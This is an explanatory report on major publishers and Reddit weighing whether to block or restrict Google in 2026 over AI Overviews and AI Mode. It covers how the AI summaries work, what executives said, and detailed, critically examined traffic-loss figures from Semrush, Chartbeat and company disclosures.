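# Publishers' reassessment of Google over AI search summaries in 2026

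## How did Google and publishers depend on each other before AI summaries?

Google Search is the world's most widely used search engine, and since the late 1990s it has been one of the main ways readers find articles on the web. In 2026 several large publishers, including USA Today Co., People Inc. and Reuters, said publicly that they were reconsidering whether to let Google use their pages. They blame a fall in visitors on the AI-written answers Google now places in its search results, but Google disputes this.

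The term "AI summaries" covers two Google products, AI Overviews and AI Mode. An AI Overview is an AI-written summary that appears above the ordinary search results and links to some sources. AI Mode is a conversational form of search that replaces the list of results with a written answer and lets the reader ask follow-up questions.

### Pages in exchange for readers

Google needs a copy of an article before anyone can find it through Google's search engine. Its crawler, Googlebot, discovers web pages and downloads their text, images and video. Google then analyses this material and stores it in a database called the index. When somebody types a query, Google matches it against the index and displays the pages it judges most relevant. Google takes no payment for crawling or ranking a page, and it does not guarantee that a page will appear.

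Publishers ordinarily charged Google nothing for the copying. They let Googlebot in because Google sent them readers, who brought advertising revenue and subscriptions, according to Tom's Guide's *What is Google Zero*. The Verge's *You can’t ignore Google Zero anymore* calls this a "deal" that worked for a long time, though it made Google more money than it made the websites.

Before AI summaries, a single search could earn advertising money for both Google and a publisher. Suppose a reader types "how to fix a lawn that's full of weeds", and a gardening magazine has an article on the subject that Googlebot has already copied. The results page shows the article's headline as a link, with a line or two of text underneath (a snippet), next to advertisements that earn money for Google. The snippet suggests that the article holds the answer but rarely gives all of it, so the reader clicks. That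 visit counts as referral traffic, the term for visits that reach a website through a link on another site. The magazine earns a little from the advertisements around the article. Occasionally, such a reader also takes out a subscription or signs up for a newsletter, and may then come back without going through Google.

How many readers visit a publisher's site from Google depends on the click-through rate, which is the number of clicks on a link, or on anything in a results page, as a share of the times Google shows it. In an invented example, Google shows the magazine's link 100,000 times in a month and the click-through rate is 5%, so the magazine gets 5,000 visits. At $20 of advertising per thousand visits, it earns $100. If the rate drops to 3%, the magazine gets 3,000 visits and its income from them falls by two fifths, to $60, even though the article ranks where it did before and Google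 shows it just as often.

Google needed publishers too, because without pages worth finding it would have had no search audience to sell to advertisers. In *Google Zero is here* (2024), Nilay Patel, The Verge's editor-in-chief, treated the whole web as Google's platform, much as YouTube is for people who make videos. He pointed out that publishers also built their sites to work in Google's Chrome browser and relied on advertising technology that Google dominates. Google could therefore earn money from the search and again from the advertisements on the publisher's page.

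Complaints about this exchange are older than AI summaries. Google had been putting facts directly on the results page for years, including in the boxes about people and places it introduced in 2012, and critics had begun to count "zero-click" searches, which end without a visit to any website. Before the AI era, Google called one such count misleading, saying that it sent billions of clicks to websites every day and had sent more traffic to the open web in every year of its existence. Both sides could be right, because if people search more, total clicks can grow while the share of searches that lead to a click shrinks.

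Publishers depended on Google more than Google depended on any one of them. Google could lose almost any single publisher without most searchers noticing, while few publishers had another source of readers on Google's scale. *Journalism Zero* (2025), a report from Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism, draws on interviews conducted in 2024 with 34 people from the news and technology industries. One interviewee with experience in both saw no "way around the platforms", because that is where the audiences are. A news executive compared the experience to improving a rented property and then being evicted by the landlord. The report does not claim that its interviewees are typical, but the events it documents also suggest that the dependence was unequal. In October 2020, Google promised news publishers an initial $1 billion over three years through Google News Showcase. In 2023,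 when California considered a bill to make platforms pay for news, Google threatened to remove links to the state's news sites from its search results, and later that year it made substantial cuts to its news division.

Klaudia Jaźwińska, who studies AI and the news industry at Columbia, said in Michigan Public's *Online news publishers face 'extinction-level event' from Google's AI-powered search* (2025) that publishers lose traffic and money when Google turns their stories into AI snippets, but would be even worse off without Google.

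### How Google makes an AI summary

AI summaries draw on the same index as ordinary search. According to Google's *AI features and your website*, a page must be indexed and eligible to appear in ordinary results with a snippet before it can be a supporting link in an AI summary. Google can therefore also use the copy that Googlebot made to send readers to the magazine when it generates summaries, subject to settings that publishers can change.

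Google shows an AI Overview, a written answer, only when its systems determine that it would add something to the ordinary results, and many searches have none. Google said in *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025) that AI Overviews might not appear for current events and breaking stories, where up-to-the-minute accuracy matters. This gave daily news some protection that recipes, health advice and product reviews did not have. AI Mode gives written answers to far more queries, but shows a list of links instead when confidence in the answer is low.

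The AI model then generates several related searches from the reader's question and runs them at the same time, a process Google calls query fan-out. For the weedy lawn, Google says these might include searches for suitable herbicides, chemical-free methods and ways to prevent weeds. Nikola Todorovic, a Google search engineer, explained on a Google podcast covered by Search Engine Journal that the system retrieves results for each search separately and then combines them into one answer. Rijo (2026) reports in *Explaining AI Mode* that Nick Fox, a Google senior vice president, has spoken of tens, hundreds or even thousands of searches for a single AI Mode request.

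For each of these searches, Google fetches relevant pages from its index and passes them to a version of Gemini adapted for search. The model bases its text on these pages, not only on its training. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or grounding. Rijo describes experiments by the agency DEJAN suggesting that AI Mode uses a faster, lower-quality retrieval system than ordinary search, but Google has not confirmed this.

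Google adds links to pages that support the AI-generated text. AI Overviews and AI Mode may use different models and methods, so the same question can produce different answers and links.

In AI Mode, readers can ask follow-up questions. Someone who has asked for a comparison of cats and dogs can type "Which one lives longer?" and get an answer about cats and dogs. In ordinary search, that second question would have produced another page of links and another chance for a publisher to get a visit.

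With a list of links, the reader had to open the gardening magazine's article to learn what to do about the weeds, and perhaps two or three other articles to compare their advice. When a model writes an AI summary, it combines the advice before the reader sees anything. The magazine's link may still be on the page, but the reader no longer needs it to get the answer. Readers might still follow the link to read more, to buy something, or to check the answer, since Google warns that AI Mode can misread a page or state something false with confidence.

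Google advises site owners to avoid what it calls commodity content, such as "7 Tips for First-Time Homebuyers", and to publish first-hand accounts, such as a couple's story of why they waived the inspection on a house. The advice is meant to help sites appear in AI summaries, but it also suggests that commodity content is the most likely to lose clicks to them. Seven general tips fit into a paragraph at the top of a results page, while a reader who wants the couple's story still has to open the article.

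### From AI Overviews to the new search box

AI Overviews began in May 2023 in an experiment called Search Generative Experience, which users had to switch on. According to Search Engine Land, Google first tested them on people who had not signed up in March 2024. The full American launch came on 14 May 2024. Elizabeth Reid, the head of Google Search, announced it under the slogan "Let Google do the searching for you" and said that Google would keep sending "valuable traffic to publishers and creators". Reid (2024), in *Generative AI in Search*, added that a link in an AI Overview gets more clicks than the same page would as an ordinary listing for that query. Even if that is true, the comparison leaves out every page the overview does not link to. Publishers could not test the claim because Google declined to separate clicks on AI Overview links from other clicks in the statistics it gives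 website owners.

AI Mode followed on 5 March 2025, as an experiment for paying subscribers in the United States. Google said in *Expanding AI Overviews and introducing AI Mode* that its keenest users wanted AI answers for more of their searches, and that more than a billion people were already using AI Overviews. On 20 May 2025 Google opened AI Mode to everyone in the United States. Reid (2025) presented it in *AI in Search* as a preview of search in general, since many of its features would later move into the main product. Google extended AI Mode to more than 40 additional countries in October 2025, according to the trade publication PPC Land.

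Much of that move happened on 19 May 2026, when Google replaced its search box with one that expands for long questions and accepts images, files and videos. Google called this the biggest upgrade to the box in over 25 years. *A new era for AI Search* also announced that readers could now ask a follow-up question directly under an AI Overview and continue into AI Mode, which had been a separate product. This matters to publishers because readers who wanted more than the overview offered used to scroll down to the links, and can now ask another question instead.

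Google said that people would continue to see a range of results as before, but publishers disagreed. In *Google's New AI-Fueled Search Bar Threatens to Further Upend Journalism Industry* (2026), Owliaei and two colleagues at the news site Truthout report that in most of their test searches, a heavy block of advertisements followed the AI Overview, then videos, short clips and discussions, with only a small part of the page left for links to articles. Theirs is an opinion article, they have a stake in the matter, and they don't give the number of searches. Google was also preparing to put advertisements inside the AI answers, as the columnist Parmy Olson described in Newsday's *Google's AI shift is causing a collective freak-out* (2026).

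On 3 June 2026, the British competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority, required Google to give publishers effective control over the use of their search content in generative AI (*Google search publisher conduct requirement*, 2026). That month Google began testing such a control with some website owners in the United Kingdom. By then, according to Google's *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners*, AI Overviews had more than 2.5 billion monthly users and AI Mode more than one billion.

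### The origin of "Google Zero"

Publishers fear "Google Zero", a term Patel coined and defined in an essay of 30 May 2024 as the time when Google Search "simply stops sending traffic" to sites run by others. Digiday, a trade publication, dates the term to 2024, but Patel wrote that his podcast listeners had been hearing it for "the last year or two", which puts its first use at about 2022 or 2023.

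The term is therefore older than AI Overviews, and Patel's main example in the essay, HouseFresh, had little to do with them. HouseFresh is a small site that reviews air purifiers. Its managing editor, Gisele Navarro, had published data on its falling search traffic months before AI Overviews launched in America. She blamed the fall on Google's attempts to fight spam and on large publishers that gamed its rankings. Google could already take away a site's readers by changing how it ranked pages.

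AI summaries gave the idea a much wider audience. Neil Vogel, chief executive of Dotdash Meredith (now People Inc.), used Google Zero as a business planning scenario, although Brian Morrissey, who interviewed him about it, thought the phrase was somewhat exaggerated. Patel has since told the New York Times that for publishers Google Zero "is already here". That is not literally true. UCLA Anderson Review cites an analysis by the research firm SparkToro in which as much as 68% of American Google searches in the first four months of 2026 ended without a click through to a public website, so about a third still led to one.

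## Which companies are reconsidering Google, and what have they said?

On 21 July 2026 The Wall Street Journal published *Google Was a Lifeline for Publishers. Now Some Are Thinking of Cutting It Off*. The article named five publishers that were weighing how, or even whether, to keep working with Google: USA Today Co., People Inc., Reuters, Politico and The Economist. It also reported that the discussion site Reddit had talked about ending Google's use of its content for AI. PPC Land noted in its account of the article that for most of the past twenty years, publishers had seen leaving Google Search as a self-inflicted wound. Now executives were discussing it in public, most of them under their own names.

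The most drastic step under discussion was blocking Googlebot entirely, which removes a site from ordinary search results as well as AI summaries. The milder opt-out that Google was testing in the United Kingdom would keep a site's pages out of AI summaries but leave them in ordinary results.

None of the six companies had cut Google off when the article appeared. USA Today Co. and People Inc. had threatened to block it, and Reuters and Politico were studying whether to restrict its access. The Economist had considered the question and was staying for the time being. Reddit was negotiating the renewal of a contract.

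### The Journal's report and its date

The Journal's article was published no later than 23 July, when Search Engine Roundtable's *Large Publishers Strongly Considering Blocking Google Search Completely* (2026) quoted from it. Its date is easy to get wrong because the dispute was in the news again in late October. On 26 October, Abu-Fadel's *Publishers report traffic losses as Google expands AI search* (2026) summarised a different article, from The Verge, about publishers' losses. On 29 October, Reddit blamed Google's AI summaries for a drop in visitors.

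The Journal corrected some of its traffic figures from the research firm Semrush on 22 July, after other outlets had begun to repeat them. The article's credibility depends more on the people it quotes. Executives at USA Today Co., People Inc., Reuters and The Economist spoke on the record. The reporting on Politico and on Reddit's internal discussions is weaker evidence because it came from unnamed people familiar with the matter, though Reddit later confirmed that it was negotiating.

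The Journal also has a stake in the story. Its owner, News Corp, is a large publisher that would gain if Google had to offer publishers better terms. The chart in the July article listed the Journal among the titles that had lost Google traffic, and the newspaper has been planning for a future with less of it. Guaglione (2025), in *How The Wall Street Journal is strategizing for ‘Google zero’*, interviewed Ed Hyatt, who runs search engine optimisation (making articles easy to find through a search engine) for the Journal's newsroom. The Journal's stake is a reason for caution about which companies the reporters chose and how dramatic the headline is. It is not much of a reason to doubt the quotations, and one of the executives, Neil Vogel of People Inc., discussed his remark with investors two weeks later without withdrawing it.

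Some later coverage claimed more than the article did. Search Engine Roundtable reported in its headline that large publishers were "strongly considering" blocking Google Search completely, but its text includes a statement from The Economist that leaving Google was not under discussion. It also lists Reddit, which reportedly planned to shut off Google's access for AI use, though that would not necessarily mean leaving search.

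### USA Today Co. and People Inc.: threats with conditions

USA Today Co., formerly called Gannett, publishes USA Today and many local newspapers across the United States. Its chief executive, Mike Reed, said, "It's time to take a stand and say enough is enough." He said the company was willing to turn off Google's access if search activity kept falling, and that it had been preparing for a future without revenue from Google traffic. The company was already fighting Google in court over the technology that places advertisements on websites.

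Reed did not say how much further USA Today's traffic from Google would have to fall to meet his condition, or over what period. That traffic had already been falling for a year when he spoke. The company could therefore claim at almost any time that the condition had been met, or wait for another quarter's figures.

According to PPC Land, the trade magazine Adweek had reported a more definite plan two weeks earlier, on 8 July. It said USA Today Co. was on a timeline of six to twelve months for delisting, or removing its pages from Google's results. Counted from that date, the period runs from January to July 2027, so the company could still be in Google's results in December 2026 without having missed its schedule or dropped the plan. The two reports do not fully agree, because a company that will leave only if traffic keeps falling has no fixed departure date. The timeline may be for preparing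 to leave, with the decision to follow, but neither Reed's remarks nor PPC Land's summary of Adweek makes this clear.

The same Adweek article described an arrangement that would let writers on Beehiiv, a newsletter platform, block Google's crawler too. It also quoted Stephanie Cohen, chief strategy officer of Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites and can block crawlers for them. Cohen wanted a technical solution that would let publishers stay discoverable without giving their content away for free. That would be an appealing alternative to delisting for a company like USA Today Co.

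People Inc. publishes magazines including People, Better Homes & Gardens and Travel + Leisure. Vogel told the Journal that "blocking them entirely is 100% on the table". The company was still letting Google copy its pages at the time, and he did not say when or under what conditions it would stop.

Vogel told investors on a call on 4 August that People Inc. was "clearly not turning this off now", although blocking Google remained an option it would keep considering (Tobitt, 2026, *People Inc not blocking Google 'at the moment'*). He cited the number of readers Google still sent. He would prefer to keep the company's pages in search but out of AI Overviews and AI Mode, just as he would keep them from any AI company without a deal. But American publishers did not have the British opt-out, so leaving Google's AI features would have meant leaving search as well.

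Vogel also said openly that the threat was meant to secure a fair economic deal for the use of People Inc.'s content, and that the company was not "galloping on a high horse". Blocking is therefore a bargaining tool, and it works only as long as Google believes the company might use it.

The threat to block Google has become more credible as People Inc. has come to rely on it less. Google supplied about 21% of the traffic to the company's 19 core brands in the second quarter of 2026, down from roughly two thirds at its peak. Losing that traffic would still hurt badly, but the company could plausibly survive it, which would have been much harder at the peak. Vogel still concluded that the 21% was worth keeping, which suggests that he wouldn't act unless Google's share fell a good deal further or the AI summaries became more damaging in some other way.

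### Reuters, Politico and The Economist: studying the question

The news agency Reuters was more guarded. "We are certainly looking at the economic trade-offs between search and AI summaries," its president, Paul Bascobert, told the Journal. Reuters said it was considering whether to block Google's bot from its consumer news product.

That product is a limited part of Reuters' business. The company gets much of its revenue from other businesses, including newspapers and broadcasters that pay to use its stories. Reuters could keep those customers even if it lost most of its readers from Google, so blocking Google is less dangerous for it than for a magazine company that depends on advertising.

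Blocking Google might also achieve less for Reuters, because its customers publish its stories on their own websites, where Googlebot can still read them. One example from this dispute is *Reddit Puts Logged in Experience First As Google AI Hits Traffic* (2026), a Reuters story on the site of Deccan Chronicle, an Indian newspaper. If Reuters blocked Google only from its own site, Google could still find a good deal of Reuters reporting elsewhere, and some of the visits Reuters gave up might go to its customers. To withhold the reporting itself, Reuters would probably have to change the terms on which it sells its stories.

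Politico, the political news site owned by the German publisher Axel Springer, also earns much of its revenue from businesses. Its employees had discussed limiting access to its free articles for Google and other bots, according to the Journal's unnamed sources. One option was a registration wall, which requires readers to create an account and log in to read free articles. A crawler that cannot log in does not get the full text.

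Unlike blocking Google, a registration wall can still let Googlebot read some or all of a page, so the publisher's headlines can stay in search results. Politico would also learn who its readers are and could write to them directly. But some people who arrive from a search result will leave when they see a login form, so Politico would lose some casual readers in order to make its articles harder to copy. Nothing in the Journal's account indicates that Politico's management had agreed to this.

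The Economist was the furthest from leaving Google and was not threatening to block it. Josh Muncke, its vice president of generative AI, described a discussion about whether to act and what would follow from either choice, but said that leaving Google entirely was not currently part of it. "Traffic can be choppy and declining, but traffic is still traffic," he said.

Another publisher in the article, Time, was trying to profit from the crawlers. Mark Howard, its chief operating officer, described people and bots as two separate audiences. Time was helping advertisers place text advertisements that readers never see but AI crawlers may find, in the hope that AI Overviews and chatbots will repeat the message. Because the plan depends on crawlers continuing to visit, Time has a reason the other publishers lack to keep giving Google access.

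Google told the Journal that its AI features send billions of clicks to the web every week and that website owners have clear controls over their content. David Buttle, who runs the media consultancy DJB Strategies, called the situation "existential for some categories of publishers" and said publishers were looking at more radical measures. The risk varies because a company that sells subscriptions or business services can withstand losing search visitors for longer than one that depends on advertising.

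### Reddit's contract with Google

Reddit differs from the other five because its users write almost everything on it, and because Google pays for the material. In 2024 the two companies signed a contract, reportedly worth $60 million a year, that allows Google to train its AI models on Reddit posts. TechSpot describes the posts as a constantly updated source of human conversation. Reddit received tens of millions of dollars shortly before it went public. At the time, it blocked other search engines from its recent content, which PPC Land says effectively made Google the only one able to index it.

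Reddit's contract with Google was close to expiring by July 2026. Bloomberg had reported in September 2025 that Reddit was exploring a new deal. On Reddit's first-quarter 2026 results call, an analyst asked Steve Huffman, the chief executive, whether the money reflected what the data was worth, and Huffman declined to discuss specifics. The Journal then reported that the companies were discussing a renewal, and that Reddit had discussed shutting off Google's access to its content for AI use.

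Reddit's complaint resembles the publishers', but Reddit had already sold its material to Google. The Next Web's *Reddit may cut Google off from its content* reports that executives wanted Google to pay according to use in the next contract. A flat fee stays at $60 million however many answers draw on Reddit's posts, whereas payments based on use would rise as AI summaries spread and could make up for some of the lost visits.

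Reddit did not deny the report. A spokesperson told CNBC that the company was "focusing on doing what's best for Reddit" in its negotiations, and that a lot had changed since the first deals. Reddit's shares fell about 9% on 22 July, the day after the report appeared.

The fee alone cannot easily explain such a fall. Google pays Reddit $60 million a year, or $15 million a quarter. That is just under 2% of Reddit's revenue in the second quarter of 2026, which was $805 million according to The Straits Times' *Reddit stock rout on lack of AI deals* (2026). Investors saw more at risk in a quarrel with Google than the fee. They hoped that licensing data for AI would grow into a second business beside advertising, and they knew that Google was an important source of new visitors.

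Reddit has some bargaining power. Its chief financial officer, Drew Vollero, calls it the "most cited source" for large language models and says it has more than 25 billion posts. That is the company's own description, but Google's willingness to pay in 2024 also suggests that Reddit's content is valuable. A single newspaper is easier to replace because others usually cover the same events, whereas a thread in which forty owners of the same model of washing machine discuss its faults may have no equivalent elsewhere.

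When Reddit published its second-quarter results on 30 July, it announced no new agreement with Google. The next day its shares fell 21%, then its steepest one-day drop since going public, even though sales had risen 61% and its revenue forecast was higher than analysts expected. Huffman called data licensing "an expanding marketplace" that went beyond Google and OpenAI, Reddit's two main licensees, and would not comment on the status of new deals. Jen Wong, the chief operating officer, said Reddit was actively talking to its partners. Besides money, executives wanted chatbot answers that draw on Reddit to show users that it is the source and give them a way to reach the site.

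In a letter to shareholders, Huffman tried to calm fears about visitor numbers by writing that people "don't want a summary of Reddit; they want Reddit", as quoted in EMARKETER's *Reddit posts 64% ad revenue jump, but Google dispute clouds outlook*. Reddit's next results made that claim harder to defend.

### Reddit's move to a login

Reddit had started to close off its content before those results came out. MediaPost's *Reddit Ending Data-Scraping, Will Keep Existing Agreements* (2026) reported on 1 October that in November the site would retire its RSS feeds, which list new posts in a form other programs can read. It would also phase out its older public data interface by March 2027. Companies with existing agreements would keep them.

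On 29 October Huffman announced a much larger change that would make Reddit a site mainly for people with accounts and require a login for most of its content. He told CNBC that visits from Google search had gone "down meaningfully in this quarter" because of the shift to AI Mode and AI Overviews. In remarks quoted by Schwartz (2026) in *Reddit Stock Drops Over 33% After Declining Google Search Traffic*, he said earlier changes to Google's ranking would "kind of come and go". He considered this one a fundamental change in how Google's product works.

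His figures were more specific than anything the five publishers had offered in July. Visits from search engines had fallen by an average of more than one million each week during October. If the decline continued, daily visitors could drop from about 130 million by a low double-digit percentage in the fourth quarter. A 10% drop would mean about 13 million fewer visitors a day.

AI summaries may not account for all of this. Schwartz also quotes Glenn Gabe, a search consultant who had followed Reddit's tens of millions of machine-translated pages across many countries. Gabe found that these pages dropped sharply in search when Google updated its ranking in May 2026 and its spam rules in June. Pages that rank lower get fewer visits even without an AI Overview above them, and a company speaking to investors has reason to prefer an explanation that affects the whole web over one that concerns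 its own translations. Still, the fall in October came months after those updates, and Reddit has more detailed visitor records than an outside consultant.

The login requirement affects most of Reddit's audience. Nearly 59% of its daily visitors in the third quarter were not logged in, according to Oberoi (2026), in *Reddit is coming for logged-out browsing, and users aren't having it*. That is roughly 77 million of about 130 million people a day. Reddit planned to test the requirement first in selected countries outside the United States. The homepage would stay open to everyone, according to Fischer (2026), in *Reddit moves to logged-in experience as AI eats search*.

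According to Vargas (2026) in *Reddit Is Going Login Only. Blame Google*, Reddit's reasons for the change include more engaged users, better ad targeting, and keeping AI companies from scraping the site (copying its pages automatically). Huffman said that Reddit was the last platform with practically unrestricted access for people without an account, and that this was largely his own doing. The login also affects the negotiations with Google, since it is difficult to charge a high price for posts that any crawler can copy for free. However, someone who finds a Reddit thread through Google may now meet a login screen, and Reddit could lose some of the search visitors it still has.

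Reddit's shares fell 29% on 30 October, a bigger one-day drop than in July, according to Slashdot's *Google's AI Overviews Lowered Reddit's Traffic. Its Stock Dropped 29%* (2026), which relays CNBC's reporting. Google was only one of the reasons. Sales growth had slowed, the forecast for the next quarter was below analysts' expectations, and the login plan added to the uncertainty about user numbers. The investment bank Citizens said that the changes in search "highlight the problem with selling content to Google", because a company that licenses its posts helps make the answers that keep visitors away.

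As of early December 2026, neither Reddit nor Google appears to have announced that the contract has been renewed or has ended.

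## How much Google traffic have publishers lost?

Most publishers get fewer visits from Google than they did in 2024. Chartbeat, which measures readership for thousands of websites, found that Google Search sent publishers about a third less traffic at the end of 2025 than a year earlier. But some sites have lost more than half of their search visits, while others have gained a third or more. The change measured for a single site can also double depending on the months compared.

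Publishers know how many visits they get from Google but rarely disclose the number, so research firms such as Semrush and Similarweb estimate it from outside. Chartbeat has better data because it draws on the sites that use its tools, but its published figures cover large groups of sites and don't name individual ones. A few publicly traded publishers also tell investors how their traffic has changed.

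### The Journal's corrected figures

The Wall Street Journal's article of 21 July 2026 used Semrush estimates of organic search traffic (visits through unpaid links in Google's results) from users in the United States. It reported that Business Insider had lost more than 85% of these visits. The next day, the Journal corrected its figures because some of the Semrush data had been inaccurate, and Business Insider's loss became 31%. According to PPC Land, the correction also reduced Politico's loss from 23% to 20% but raised CNN's from about 25% to 31%.

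The corrected article measures the change in two ways. Its text compares June 2026 with June 2025, while its chart compares the monthly average for the past year with that of the year before. USA Today's national paper lost 18% on the June comparison and 28% on the averages. Business Insider lost 31% and 43% on the same two measures.

Both measures can be right about the same site. Suppose a site got 100,000 visits a month until the end of 2024 and has had 70,000 a month ever since. Comparing June 2026 with June 2025 shows no loss, but the twelve-month average falls by 18%, because the earlier year includes six months from before the drop. If the site had instead kept its 100,000 visits through March 2026 and then fallen to 70,000, the June comparison would show a loss of 30% and the averages a loss of 7.5%.

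The averages for USA Today and Business Insider fell by more than the June figures, which suggests that both sites had already lost many visits by June 2025. Older estimates support this for Business Insider. A June 2025 Journal article, excerpted by Claremont McKenna College, cites Similarweb data showing that the site's organic search traffic fell 55% between April 2022 and April 2025. HuffPost lost just over half of its search traffic over the same three years, and The Washington Post lost nearly as much. Two of those years came before Google launched AI Overviews to the American public.

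The June comparison was more useful to a publisher deciding in July 2026 whether Google was still worth having, since it was closer to what Google was sending at the time. The averages are better for comparing sites, because one big story can distort a single month. By the averages, The Washington Post lost 44%, Reuters 35% and People about 3%, while The Guardian gained about 16% and the BBC 15%.

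The original chart had spread before most people heard of the correction. Glenn Gabe, the search consultant who had followed Reddit's translated pages, shared the chart in a post that drew 28,000 views, and another consultant, Cyrus Shepard, reposted the full text of the article. Many web pages still carry the old numbers, including any that put Business Insider's loss of Google traffic at more than 85%.

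Some reported declines cover all visits to a site, including those from people who typed in the address or followed a link on social media, so they aren't comparable with declines in Google traffic. In July 2025, for example, Michigan Public reported Similarweb estimates that total traffic had dropped in a year by about 30% at CNN and around 40% at Business Insider and HuffPost.

### What publishers report about themselves

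Ziff Davis, the owner of CNET, IGN, PCMag and Everyday Health, has given the clearest figure of any large publisher. Its chief executive, Vivek Shah, told analysts on 6 November 2026 that visits from Google's organic results had fallen about 37% in the third quarter compared with a year earlier, after a drop of about 23% the year before. For every 100 visits Google sent in the third quarter of 2024, it sent about 49 two years later. The technology and shopping sites had the steepest declines. Shah said the company was "not planning on a search recovery" (Rijo, 2026, *Ziff Davis loses 37% of Google traffic*).

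Shah also said that links to Ziff Davis pages had appeared about 2.7 billion times in AI Overviews and AI Mode, close to ten times the number of clicks the company received from Google Search. *Ziff Davis Google Referrals* (Torossian, 2026) reports a caution from Matt Southern of Search Engine Journal that the click count covers all clicks from Google Search, on ordinary results as well as on links in AI summaries. As of 8 November, Google still did not report clicks on AI links separately, so nobody outside Google can work out from these numbers how often readers click a link in an AI summary.

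Ten appearances per click would not be alarming in any case, because an ordinary search result with a 5% click-through rate appears twenty times for every click. Google was showing Ziff Davis's pages in AI summaries very often while the company's visits from Google fell by more than a third, so the pages had not simply vanished from Google.

People Inc. reports a broader measure, core sessions, which counts visits to the 19 sites the company considers most important, including People, Allrecipes, Investopedia and Better Homes & Gardens. Core sessions fell 26%, from 2.17 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to 1.61 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *People Inc. loses 26% of core web sessions* (Rijo, 2026). The decline in the third quarter of 2025 was only 6%, according to Digiday's *People Inc. strikes Microsoft AI licensing deal*.

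Core sessions include visits from every source, so the 26% doesn't measure lost Google traffic. A closer measure is Google's share of People Inc.'s traffic, which fell to 25% in the first quarter of 2026 from more than half two years earlier. Unless total traffic grew over that period, visits from Google must have fallen by more than half, which would put the company in much the same position as Ziff Davis.

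The losses probably vary widely within the company. Semrush's average for People, the celebrity magazine, fell by only about 3%, while the whole group of 19 sites lost a quarter of its visits. The periods and measures differ, but a gap that large suggests other sites did much worse. Allrecipes and Investopedia cover practical questions ("how long do I roast a chicken", "what is a bond") that Google can often answer in a few sentences.

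USA Today Co. had 161 million unique visitors a month in the third quarter of 2026, down 14% from 187 million a year earlier. That fall is smaller than either of Semrush's figures for its national newspaper. The company counts each person once a month, so a reader who drops from five visits to one does not lower the total. The total also includes the group's many local papers and readers who do not come from Google.

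Companies choose what to disclose, and those with heavy losses have a reason to mention Google when explaining weak results. A survey by Digital Content Next, a trade association whose members include The New York Times and Condé Nast, covers publishers that said nothing to investors. It asked 19 of the association's roughly 40 members about their Google referrals in May and June 2025, and Digiday reports that most had lost between 1% and 25% compared with a year earlier. The sample was small and the association campaigns for publishers, but these losses are lower than most of the figures that made headlines. AI Mode had barely opened to the American public at the time, so the survey probably understates losses in late 2026.

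Digiday's *Dow Jones, Business Insider and other publishers on AI-driven search* (2026) reports that well over half of the publishers who answered a survey in the fourth quarter of 2025 said their traffic had declined, while a sizeable minority apparently reported no decline.

### Chartbeat's count across thousands of sites

Chartbeat has the broadest measurements of actual visits. It found that Google Search referrals to more than 2,500 news sites fell 33% worldwide and 38% in the United States between November 2024 and November 2025 (Tobitt, 2026, *Global publisher Google traffic dropped by a third in 2025*).

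The same data show a much smaller loss since May 2023, of 21% worldwide and 22% in the United States. American referrals in November 2025 were 38% lower than a year earlier but only 22% lower than in May 2023, so they must have risen by about 26% between May 2023 and November 2024. The choice of starting date can therefore make the loss look larger or smaller.

Part of the 38% fall may be a return to normal, because the United States held a presidential election in November 2024 and people search for news more than usual during elections. The election does not explain much of the worldwide fall, however. Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026) reports that Chartbeat found nearly the same drop, 34%, in page views from Google Search between December 2024 and December 2025.

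These figures leave out Google Discover, a feed of suggested articles that readers see on their phones without searching. Discover traffic also fell, by 21% worldwide in the year to November 2025. Some measures combine Discover with search, so a rise in one can hide a fall in the other.

Search can supply a steady share of a site's traffic while sending it fewer visits, as long as other traffic falls too. If a site gets 20 of its 100 visits from search and a year later 16 of 80, the share is 20% both times, but search visits have fallen by a fifth. In August 2025 the trade publication Press Gazette used Chartbeat data to show that search, including Discover, supplied 19.0% of major news publishers' traffic that July, compared with 15.5% in January 2019. Search Engine Roundtable's *Chartbeat* (2025) called it the first study to support Google's position that clicks were stable, but these percentages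 don't show whether the number of clicks changed.

A figure that publishers prefer has the same problem. Google web search supplied 51% of news publishers' referrals in 2023 and 27% in the last quarter of 2025, and PPC Land took this to mean that publishers had lost half their Google Search traffic. But part of the drop in share could come from growth in other sources. Chartbeat's visit counts are a better guide than either percentage, and they show a large fall in 2025.

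Visits from Google fell by a third, but average weekly page views across all the publishers Chartbeat measures fell by only 6% between 2024 and 2025, which Axios describes as normal for a year without a major election. The smaller figure is plausible, since Google supplies about a fifth of traffic and losing a third of that would reduce the total by roughly 6% or 7%. Readers who came directly, through email or through apps made up for some of the loss. Chatbots hardly helped, together supplying less than 1% of referrals even though page views from ChatGPT more than tripled during 2025.

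### The study in which search traffic rose

By contrast, XSquareSEO, an Indian firm that sells search engine optimisation, found in May 2026 that combined search traffic to 44 major American publishers had grown by 5%. Using Semrush's data, it estimated 54.59 billion visits from June 2022 to May 2024 and 57.32 billion from June 2024 to May 2026, according to PPC Land (2026).

Two publishers accounted for the whole increase. Visits to ESPN, the sports network, rose from 4.72 billion to 6.85 billion, a gain equal to more than three quarters of the group's net increase. Visits to The New York Times rose from 4.1 billion to 5.7 billion (Salivio, 2026, *Google search traffic shifts towards big publishers*). Traffic to the other 42 publishers fell by about 2%.

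Among those 42, both gains and losses were large. MSN, which republishes other companies' articles, gained 31%, Newsweek 30%, CBS News 24% and the Associated Press 20%. SFGate, a San Francisco news site, lost 57%, Vox 54%, The Atlantic 52%, Bloomberg 41% and Forbes 37%. Together, PPC Land and Salivio name 13 publishers that gained, 16 that lost and one, Fox News, that stayed level.

XSquareSEO concluded that Google's traffic is moving away from mid-sized publishers that grew by attracting strangers through search, and toward large institutions that people would seek out anyway. ESPN fits this pattern well, since many people who search for a team or last night's score are happy to land on a site they already know. But the pattern doesn't explain why The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal, which are as well known as any newspaper in America, each lost about 35%, while Axios, a much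 younger company, had the largest percentage gain of all 44. XSquareSEO acknowledged that changes in paywalls, web addresses or the number of articles a publisher produces could also have affected individual results.

The study's figure for Axios deserves particular caution. It shows search traffic growing by 80%, from 75 million visits to 135 million. But in *The digital world disruption* (2026), published in July, Axios said Google had "basically stopped sending people to websites", including its own. Axios gave no numbers for its site, and it had some interest in describing search as finished because it was working with other companies to get their material into chatbot answers. However, Axios can see its own visitor records, while Semrush is estimating from outside.

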